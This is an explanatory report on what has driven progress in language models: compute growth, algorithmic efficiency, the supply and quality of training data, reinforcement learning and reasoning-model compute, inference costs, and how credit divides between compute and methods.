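If most gains grow with compute, developers with large budgets benefit more from the same published methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

But a single H100 at 40% utilization performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in only 25 seconds. Even a hobbyist who rents eight of them for three hours has about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, at which the fitted curves give Transformers a gain of over 300-fold. Small developers therefore still benefit substantially from scale-dependent methods, though less than the leading laboratories do. They may find it harder to discover such methods, because an innovation that helps only in large runs can look useless or even harmful in a small trial, and a developer who can't afford the large run will discard it.

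If compute stopped growing, algorithmic efficiency would also improve more slowly. Using the earlier version of the paper, Forethought compares the 21,400-fold gain along the actual path of compute with a gain of only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. With compute held constant, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain comes from one change, the switch to Transformers.

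At 10¹⁸ FLOP, Chinchilla's allocation is hardly better than Kaplan's. Without that switch, the latest reconstruction therefore leaves only the 2.6-fold gain from mixture of experts and newer components, which averages 17% a year from 2017 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm itself brought a less than tenfold gain from 2018 to early 2026, or at most about 30% a year. This guess relies partly on the same experiments, so it is not independent confirmation.

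Forethought concludes that a legal limit on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than earlier estimates of algorithmic progress implied. This conclusion holds for pretraining methods like those Gundlach and colleagues tested. Distillation and better training data can also let a smaller run reach a given capability, and neither the 155-fold nor the 17% figure includes their effects.

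## How much data there is, what its quality contributes, and whether it will run out

The experiments with older training methods used the same text throughout, so they don't show how much of the progress came from data. Larger training runs also need more text. Under the Chinchilla formula, fivefold yearly growth in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text each year, but the supply of human-written text grows much more slowly.

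### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. They started from the pages that search engines index:

tokens = web pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

Villalobos and colleagues use the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, as a proxy for the number of web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. They drew each value at random from its range of uncertainty instead of using single values, and got a median of 510 trillion tokens with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

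Much of this text is of little use. Filtering experiments suggested that developers can train on 10 to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. That leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. But developers can train on good text more than once, and Villalobos and colleagues assumed that this could increase the effective supply three- to fivefold. The 300 trillion figure already includes this repetition. Epoch AI, which published the work, gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

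Text "runs out" in this sense when a single training run uses the whole stock. Villalobos and colleagues estimated when this would happen by combining two projections of training set size. One extended past growth of 2.4-fold a year from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other calculated the size from a forecast of training compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. Their combined estimate was between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, when a run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

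That is a hundred times Grok 4's compute. If the compute used in the largest training run grew fivefold a year from July 2025, it would reach that level in mid-2028. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have recently, it would take until mid-2030. A hardware slowdown would therefore also postpone the shortage of text.

The training sets that developers disclose have grown more slowly than projected. Llama 3.1 405B used 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, and growth of 2.4-fold a year would have taken that figure to about 90 trillion by 2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion, according to *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that used only about 12.5 trillion, some 70% of them from collections that Nvidia had published. Developers of closed models rarely publish their token counts,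 so larger training sets may exist.

If training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year from DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion in early 2029. At about 1.4-fold a year, the growth rate between Llama and DeepSeek, they would get there in late 2032, although two models are weak evidence of a trend.

Text can also run short well before compute reaches 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion for each token, so by the 6ND rule its training took about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It used twice as much text as Llama with a quarter of the compute, which makes the model cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that using five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla recipe's 20 would bring the shortage forward by a year. V4-Pro used about 650 per active parameter, more than 30 times the recipe's ratio.

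Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, outside the public web, closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Training on private messages would violate users' privacy, and no single developer could get hold of all of them. Even if one did, the extra text would last only about another year and a half, because demand grows so quickly. Paying people to write isn't practical at this scale either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

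### Training on the same text again

Training on the same text more than once can stretch the stock of data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models and found that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model after one pass over 178 billion tokens.

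They adapted the Chinchilla formula by replacing the number of training tokens with an effective number:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The fitted value of R* is about 15. Four passes over the same text are then worth one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, and 16 passes are worth one pass over 10.5 times as much. More passes can't raise this multiple above 16.

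Under this formula, extra passes never do harm. In practice they can, because a model eventually starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore counted repeated tokens as fresh and added a penalty. In its simplest form the penalty is

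P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. It rises with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the text. They tested their full version by training the model that each formula recommended for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Muennighoff formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, and theirs 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model did better, giving the correct next token an average probability of 5.6% compared with 5.2%.

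Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly, by comparing each repeated run with single-pass runs of the same model. A token was worth 87 to 102% of a fresh one on the second pass. The number of passes at which repeated tokens were on average worth half as much as fresh ones was about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D counts all training tokens, including repeats. This gives 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. The text is then worth 3.3 and 5.8 times as much as a single pass over it, which is close to the three- to fivefold stretch that Villalobos and colleagues assumed.

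That formula is based on models with at most 361 million parameters, so applying it to frontier models is a long extrapolation. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same text, the best number of passes through it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. If models keep growing while the stock of text doesn't, repetition will help less.

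Developers can also spend compute to learn more from the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the data at 200 million tokens and set no limit on compute. The usual approach of making more passes over the data and adding parameters got the loss no lower than 3.75. They then used up to 30 times the standard amount of weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. With this change, larger models kept improving, towards a limit of 3.43. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the limit to 3.17.

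The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that last figure, which is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best combination that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the usual recipe with 3.75 times as much text. Training those five models for 16 passes each over the data would take about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly ten thousand times as much as a Chinchilla-style run on 200 million tokens. Methods like these use more compute to get by with less data, so a hardware slowdown would make them harder to use.

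Methods that need less compute bring smaller gains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that hiding random parts of the input during training has about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in computer code could double the effective amount of text, even for tasks in ordinary language.

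### What better data contributes

None of this accounts for improvements in the text itself. Some researchers argue that most of what is called algorithmic progress is progress in data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Llama 2 but is far more capable. On this view, the models differ mainly because Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from large amounts of mathematics, code and question-answering text that resembles what benchmarks test. Llama 2 may know more about obscure web content that benchmarks don't test, such as old forum posts.

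The argument applies best to estimates based on benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate used loss on ordinary text, and training on exam-style questions would do little to lower that loss.

An experiment published in September 2026 tried to separate the contributions of model recipes and data to progress in pretraining. The researchers took recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo 2, and public data collections from the same years. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest was UltraFineWeb, a far larger one whose makers trained a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. The researchers trained models with different combinations of recipes and collections, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

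At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, or 1.51-fold per year. The newer recipe cut it 3.7-fold, or 1.24-fold per year. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the combined gain.

The researchers concluded that the gains are mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variance in scores. But additive scores don't mean that the compute savings multiply. Multiplying the separate savings of 12-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold, whereas switching to the newest data and recipe together improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

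The researchers also gave several reasons why the result may not hold for frontier models. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four million times as much compute as their largest runs. Careful data selection helps a small model a lot because its capacity is limited, while a large model can learn what is useful even from mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run would have to repeat dozens of times. Finally, small runs can't show the benefit of the many changes to model design that were meant to keep very large runs stable or make them possible at all.

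The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and program code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in English. A coding benchmark might reverse the order. So the experiment is good evidence that data contributed more than model design to small models' scores on such tests, but weak evidence about how much each contributed at the frontier.

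Progress of this kind could also run out. Most of the collections are selected from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and each improvement in filtering leaves less junk to remove.

### Text written by models

Developers also train models on text generated by other models, known as synthetic data. According to a report that Villalobos and colleagues cite, OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model's output largely reflects what it already learned, so it is not obvious that training on that output adds anything.

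Training repeatedly on model-generated text can make models worse. Models tend to underproduce rare words, facts and styles, so a model trained on another model's output gets less variety than the original text had, and its own output varies even less. Villalobos and colleagues reviewed studies in which text became more uniform and less realistic over successive rounds of training. Keeping human-written text in the mixture reduced the damage.

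Kim and colleagues obtained a gain under those conditions. They trained a model with 300 million parameters, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size from scratch on a mixture of that text and the original training text. The new model clearly outperformed the best one they could train on the original text alone. One theoretical explanation is that two models that start from different random parameters learn different patterns from the same text, so the new model ends up with some of the first model's patterns as well as some of its own.

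Distillation from a stronger teacher gives a larger gain. Eight of these models averaged together reached a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for the best single one. A single student trained on their output reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the improvement (calculated from unrounded losses) with an eighth of the compute to run. These results come from only 200 million tokens of web text, and nobody has published a comparable test at the frontier.

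Distillation is still common in commercial models. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes how Mistral made three small models by removing parts of a 24-billion-parameter model step by step and training what remained to imitate the original. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for different fields, then distilled them into V4.

Synthetic data can be better than its source when a program can check it. If a model attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times and a checker keeps only the correct proofs, those proofs are better on average than the model's usual output. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, because the rules determine the winner. No comparable check exists for the quality of an essay or a business plan.

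### Tasks and environments for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program or another model scores the results. The attempts are new training data, but developers have to build most of the tasks from scratch, whereas pretraining could draw on a web that already existed.

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 companies that sell such tasks together with environments, the simulated software in which a model attempts them. Some hire programmers to copy websites such as DoorDash so that a model can practise placing orders. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, which implies that it has spent several million dollars. It can reuse the copies for later models.

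Coding tasks are in the greatest demand. The SWE-rebench project produced them automatically, starting with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to open-source software. It kept those that fixed a clearly described problem and came with tests, and used a language model to work out how to install each program. It then ran the tests and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes. DeepSeek used a similar number, 24,667, to train V3.2.

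Developers can create as many extra training tasks as they like by having a model insert bugs into working programs, but these tasks are less realistic. Kourabi and Patel believe that some defunct start-ups now find buyers simply because their private code can become training tasks.

In fields without automatic tests, developers need people such as doctors, lawyers and financial analysts to write tasks, model solutions and marking schemes, and usually hire them through contracting firms. Scale AI, formerly the largest of these firms, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024. Kourabi and Patel put the annual revenue of its rival Surge at close to $1 billion. These figures cover all kinds of human-made data and many customers, while OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Data is therefore still a much smaller expense than compute, although its cost may rise as developers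 move into fields where expertise is scarcer.

### Whether data will hold progress back

Models need all this data because they learn far less from each example than people do. Someone who heard 150 words a minute during every waking hour would hear about a billion words by age 20. DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens come to about 26 trillion words, or 25,000 times as many. The comparison is not quite fair, since people also learn by seeing and acting, and a model covers far more subjects than any person. Still, the fivefold saving in data that Kim and colleagues project is small compared with that gap.

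Some researchers conclude that advanced AI is further off than benchmarks suggest. They argue that if developers have to buy demonstrations and build environments for each new skill, the models still lack the general ability to learn that people have, and covering the whole economy this way would be slow and expensive. Others reply that developers could succeed anyway by identifying valuable skills that models lack and building data for them job by job, while AI systems take over more of that work and skills begin to carry over between tasks.

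Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a scenario in which AI systems can do AI research and improve their own software in a self-reinforcing cycle, without needing more chips. It argues that data bottlenecks would slow this cycle but not stop it from accelerating. Software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so it does not require ever more text. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.

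Forethought expects two kinds of delay. First, developers have so far improved data by extracting it from people and from things people made. Once AI systems surpass the best human experts, they will have to create better examples themselves, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Second, current models learned methods such as the Transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs. A method newly invented by an AI system would come with none, so the next model would at first be worse at using it.

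Forethought expects progress to keep accelerating because it thinks these handicaps stay roughly constant. If successive steps of progress would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and poorer data makes each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months. Each step is still a quarter shorter than the last, so progress still speeds up. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

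The argument depends heavily on that assumption. If good data instead became harder to make with every step, and the handicap grew by a third each time, every step in the example would take 18 months and there would be no acceleration. Forethought points out that data in many fields has already come close to the level of human experts, apparently without a clear slowdown. That is mildly reassuring about reaching expert level, but it is little evidence about going far beyond it.

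AI would then need new data to learn the rest of the economy's jobs. Forethought expects AI researchers to have found much more efficient learning methods by that stage, and argues that such methods carry over between fields even when trained models do not. For example, AlphaZero's learning method works for both chess and Go, though a network trained on one cannot play the other. For a learner as efficient as a person, four months of recordings from 1,000 people at work would supply over 300 years of experience in a job. Companies may not agree to share such recordings, since their data often gives them an edge over competitors.

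Forethought is more cautious about the period before AI systems can do AI research. It thinks limited data is already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. Code is plentiful, but few records show how a good researcher decides which experiment to run. If skills learned through reinforcement learning transfer poorly, developers may have to build tasks for most parts of a researcher's job, which could significantly delay the start of the cycle.

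## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on producing answers

Once the tasks for reinforcement learning are built, the model has to attempt them many times, and the 6ND estimate of pretraining compute doesn't include those attempts. This omission mattered little until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

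Since then, pretraining compute has been a poor guide to which model is best. In Epoch AI's data for the ECI, the full version of o1, from December 2024, scores 142.7. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two months later after a much larger pretraining run, scores 137.6. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a closer comparison because both were built on the same pretrained model. R1 came out less than four weeks after V3 and scores 6.6 points higher. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental model related to R1, took 100,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. That was only 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

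### One step of reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. In their standard setup, each step used 48 problems. One group of chips, the generators, ran the model to produce 16 attempts per problem, each up to about 14,300 tokens long. A program scored the attempts. A second group of chips, the trainers, then adjusted the parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

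"Better" here means better than the model's other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the 16 attempts

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

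For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N, so training accounts for three quarters of the arithmetic but a smaller share of chip time. The model generates tokens one after another, and the chips running it must read its parameters from memory at each step, so they work well below peak speed. Chips also sit idle while generation and training wait for each other. Khatri and colleagues reduced this idle time by sending new parameters to the generating chips while they were still producing text, and the model approached a similar final score with much less compute.

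Reinforcement learning yields little information for the compute it uses. When answers run to full length, one step produces 11 million tokens but only 768 scores, whereas pretraining on 11 million tokens would give the model a correction for every token. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

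### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues ran experiments totalling more than 400,000 chip-hours and fitted this curve to the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Unlike pretraining loss, the score levels off at a ceiling that depends on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while several other common adjustments mostly changed how quickly the model approached it. Some recipes that led in short runs fell behind in long ones.

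A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run closely predicted the next 50,000. That is only a doubling, and developers extrapolate much further with pretraining scaling laws. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that such predictions are more reliable for some training tasks and test subjects than for others.

A better pretrained model also gains more from reinforcement learning. A later update to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that, in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger mixture-of-experts model matched and then passed an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

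One possible reason is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at choosing among methods it already has. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. After training, the models usually solved more mathematics problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, which suggests they had become more reliable and less varied. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches in a set of attempts fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

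However, on a planning task that one model rarely solved before training, training raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. About an eighth of the trained model's answers used an approach that didn't appear in the original model's 16 attempts, although more attempts might have produced some of these approaches. The models were fairly small and were trained for 200 steps, so the experiments don't establish how far reinforcement learning can extend a frontier model's abilities beyond those it gained in pretraining.

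### How longer answers raise scores

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so if it has to answer immediately, it can do very little computation to find the answer. Writing out intermediate steps lets it build on earlier results, check them and try something else when they are wrong.

OpenAI published a curve of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. As Ord describes it, the score rose from about 20% to 80% as inference compute increased a hundredfold. Each tenfold increase added about 30 percentage points, so going from 50% to 80% took ten times as much compute as going from 20% to 50%. The curve has to flatten before it reaches 100%. Ord finds similar slopes for other reasoning models and tests, though some level off below 80%.

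OpenAI's companion chart shows that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope of the other chart.

### How large the gain was

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match the reasoning model o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They based this on the trend in scores among OpenAI's GPT models, as in Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b. Other benchmarks and pairs of models gave gains between 1-fold and 100-fold, with a central estimate of about tenfold. At fivefold growth a year, frontier training compute takes 1.4 years to grow tenfold, but the early reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models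 they came from.

The estimate is based on few models. For Anthropic, Ho and Berg had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. They could not use DeepSeek's pair of models, partly because one of them, V3, had already learned from an earlier reasoning model. The GPT trend also counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute, which makes the gain from reasoning look smaller than it was.

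The tenfold figure also includes the benefit of using more compute for each answer. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the Claude gain to training and half to longer thinking. Ord uses the same data but attributes most of the gain to longer thinking. Their estimates differ because Ord compares the models at equal answer lengths. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and Ho and Berg count the benefit of those tokens as a training gain.

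### Whether reasoning caused the faster trend

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The trend line for reasoning models started 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

These lines can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the comparison is largely between older and newer models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning arrived within the same few months. It found faster progress on three of four measures. Two separate lines predicted later results best, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI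 capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the speed-up to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. That date is imprecise because it was fitted to so few record-setting models.

The kinds of task that improved are better evidence. The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's wider set showed essentially no benefit from reasoning. For instance, reasoning models did little better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction.

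Together with comparisons such as V3 and R1, this makes it likely that reasoning caused much of the initial jump. The fast progress afterwards is harder to explain, because pretraining, data and research spending also kept changing.

### Catching up with pretraining

Part of the explanation may be that reinforcement learning initially used little compute. As the table shows, developers could increase that amount tenfold at almost no extra cost.

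| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute, relative to pretraining | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01× | 1.01× |
| 10% | 1.1× | 1.09× |
| 100% | 2× | 1.8× |
| 1,000% | 11× | 5.5× |

Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to its successor, o3, and a similar one from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, written when reasoning models were less than a year old, predicted that reinforcement learning might reach the limit set by total training compute within a year. Its growth would then slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year. A hardware slowdown would then also limit reinforcement learning, because it could no longer grow faster by taking a larger share of the compute.

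xAI may have got there first. A chart it showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that the model had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point but had not reached it. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (2026), he still saw some gains to come and expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027 onwards rather than in 2026. Laboratories usually keep the relevant figures secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the catch-up is over. Record ECI scores up to June 2026 stayed close to a straight line, but better methods or longer answers could have kept them there after the growth of reinforcement learning slowed.

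Ord expects little from further growth. He estimates that matching the gain from one of the hundredfold increases in pretraining compute between GPT models would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so it would need a millionfold increase. Starting from Grok 4, that increase would use as much electricity as the world produces in five years.

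This calculation depends heavily on the slope of OpenAI's charts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the slope comes from a few points on axes without absolute numbers, and that better methods can change it. Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one, although at much smaller scale. On Ord's figures, raising the AIME score from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, but with twice the slope it would take only 100 times as much. The millionfold figure is therefore too uncertain to show that reinforcement learning is nearly exhausted, but the early growth, which took little compute, still can't be repeated.

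### What each answer costs

If reinforcement learning gets too expensive to scale up, developers can still have models use more tokens per answer. Ord worries that this cost recurs with every answer, whereas a developer pays for training once and spreads the expense over all its users. An answer that needs 30 times as many tokens costs 30 times as much to produce.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord applied this argument to METR's time horizons, dividing the cost of running a model on a task by the hours the task would take a person. o3 cost about $40 per human hour at the task length where it was cheapest, but $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, so the horizon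 trend may partly reflect higher spending on each task. The evidence is limited, as Ord acknowledges, because he read the costs off a chart covering a handful of models, and METR may have overestimated the prices of OpenAI's models.

Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks need more inference compute but argues that the high cost is temporary. It roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year, as smaller models catch up with larger ones, models reason more concisely and chips improve. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year.

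At Epoch AI's rate, work that o3 did for $350 an hour would cost $35 to $70 an hour one year later, well below the human wage. But by then developers would have built models for harder tasks, and those would bring new high costs. Gundlach and colleagues also found this pattern in benchmark prices. Ord's argument therefore applies mainly to people who want the newest capability immediately, while Epoch AI's applies mainly to those who can wait. Epoch AI also warns that the savings could slow if very small models prove too limited for general work, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models. A hardware slowdown would directly remove one source of savings.

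### Serving users and training models

Longer answers can also leave less compute for training, because both use the same kinds of chip. The chips that generate answers during a reinforcement learning run do the same work as those that answer customers, so a developer can often move capacity from one to the other. In the short run the developer has a fixed number of chips, and each one it uses to serve customers is one fewer for training or experiments. But it can't simply favour training, because revenue from customers helps pay for the next chips.

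Frontier developers already spend more on running models than on training them, according to Ord. Extended thinking increased Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10- to 20-fold in Epoch AI's tests, so answering the same number of questions takes far more compute. Agents, which use software tools to work through long tasks, add to the demand because they must also keep long records of their work in memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a compute shortage soon if current trends continue, with access to the most capable models becoming more expensive and everyday users moving to smaller ones.

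Developers could therefore have many more chips and still struggle to find enough for training. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could be enough to run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Running that many agents would use all of that memory, leaving none for training.

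## How much of the growth in capability came from compute and how much from algorithms

The simplest way to divide the credit between compute and algorithmic efficiency is to compare the logarithms of their yearly growth factors:

compute's share = log(compute growth) / (log(compute growth) + log(efficiency growth))

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts yearly growth at fivefold for training compute and two- to sixfold for algorithmic efficiency. In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess for efficiency is tenfold a year.

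The fivefold rate describes the largest training runs, not the best models. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, which is growth of at most 1.55-fold a year. The table gives compute's share at both rates.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share, largest runs (5× a year) | Compute's share, best models (1.55× a year) |
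|---|---|---|
| 2× | 70% | 39% |
| 3× | 59% | 29% |
| 6× | 47% | 20% |
| 10× | 41% | 16% |

Whether compute looks like the main driver of capability growth depends about as much on which models are tracked as on the disputed efficiency rate. Methods and data together account for the growth that compute does not.

Ho and colleagues' 2025 capability scores, which combine many benchmarks, imply a nearly even split between compute and improvements in methods and data. The best models' score rose by 0.55 a year, of which methods and data account for 0.297, or 54%. Compute would account for the remaining 0.253 if it grew about 4.5-fold a year, using their average estimate of how much additional compute raises the score. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown at close to that rate, so the numbers are at least consistent, but the estimate of compute's effect is based on only 12 Llama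 models.

### Averaging over every order

Dividing up an improvement in performance is harder, because the credit for each change depends on which change comes first. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and that more compute and better methods would each halve its errors. If the compute is added first, it removes 20 errors and the better methods then remove 10. If the methods are added first, they remove 20 and the compute removes 10. Compute's share of the improvement is therefore two thirds if it comes first and one third if it comes second.

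A Shapley decomposition, an idea from game theory, averages each factor's credit over every possible order of adding the factors. In this example, compute and methods get half each. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used it for image classifiers. They fitted a formula for accuracy and applied it to pairs of well-known models. Better methods supplied 25 to 71% of the improvement, more compute 29 to 50%, and more training images up to 28%. Methods mattered most in the early years, supplying 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 but 34% of the improvement from ResNet-50 to ViT-e, a much larger later model.

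Ho and colleagues did the same in 2024 with their formula for language models, measuring how far each factor reduced the predicted error.

| From | To | More parameters | More data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
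| Transformer (2018) | Gopher | 56% | 31% | 13% |

Parameters and data together determine training compute, so their contributions can be added to give compute's share. Across all the pairs of models that Ho and colleagues compared, compute supplied 60 to 95% of the improvement and better methods supplied 5 to 40%. The share from methods is smaller among later models. Ho and colleagues think this is because compute grew faster, since they found no sign that methods improved more slowly after the Transformer.

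Their growth rates imply a smaller share for compute. They estimate that from 2014 to 2023 training compute grew about a million-fold and efficiency about 22,000-fold, which makes compute's share 58%. This differs from the Shapley result partly because it is a share of growth in effective compute rather than of the change in predicted error. The pairs of models used in the Shapley decomposition also may not have followed the average trend. The decomposition depends on the fitted formula too. Models grew larger as methods improved, and if the formula attributes too much of the progress to size, averaging over every order in which the changes could be made won't correct the error.

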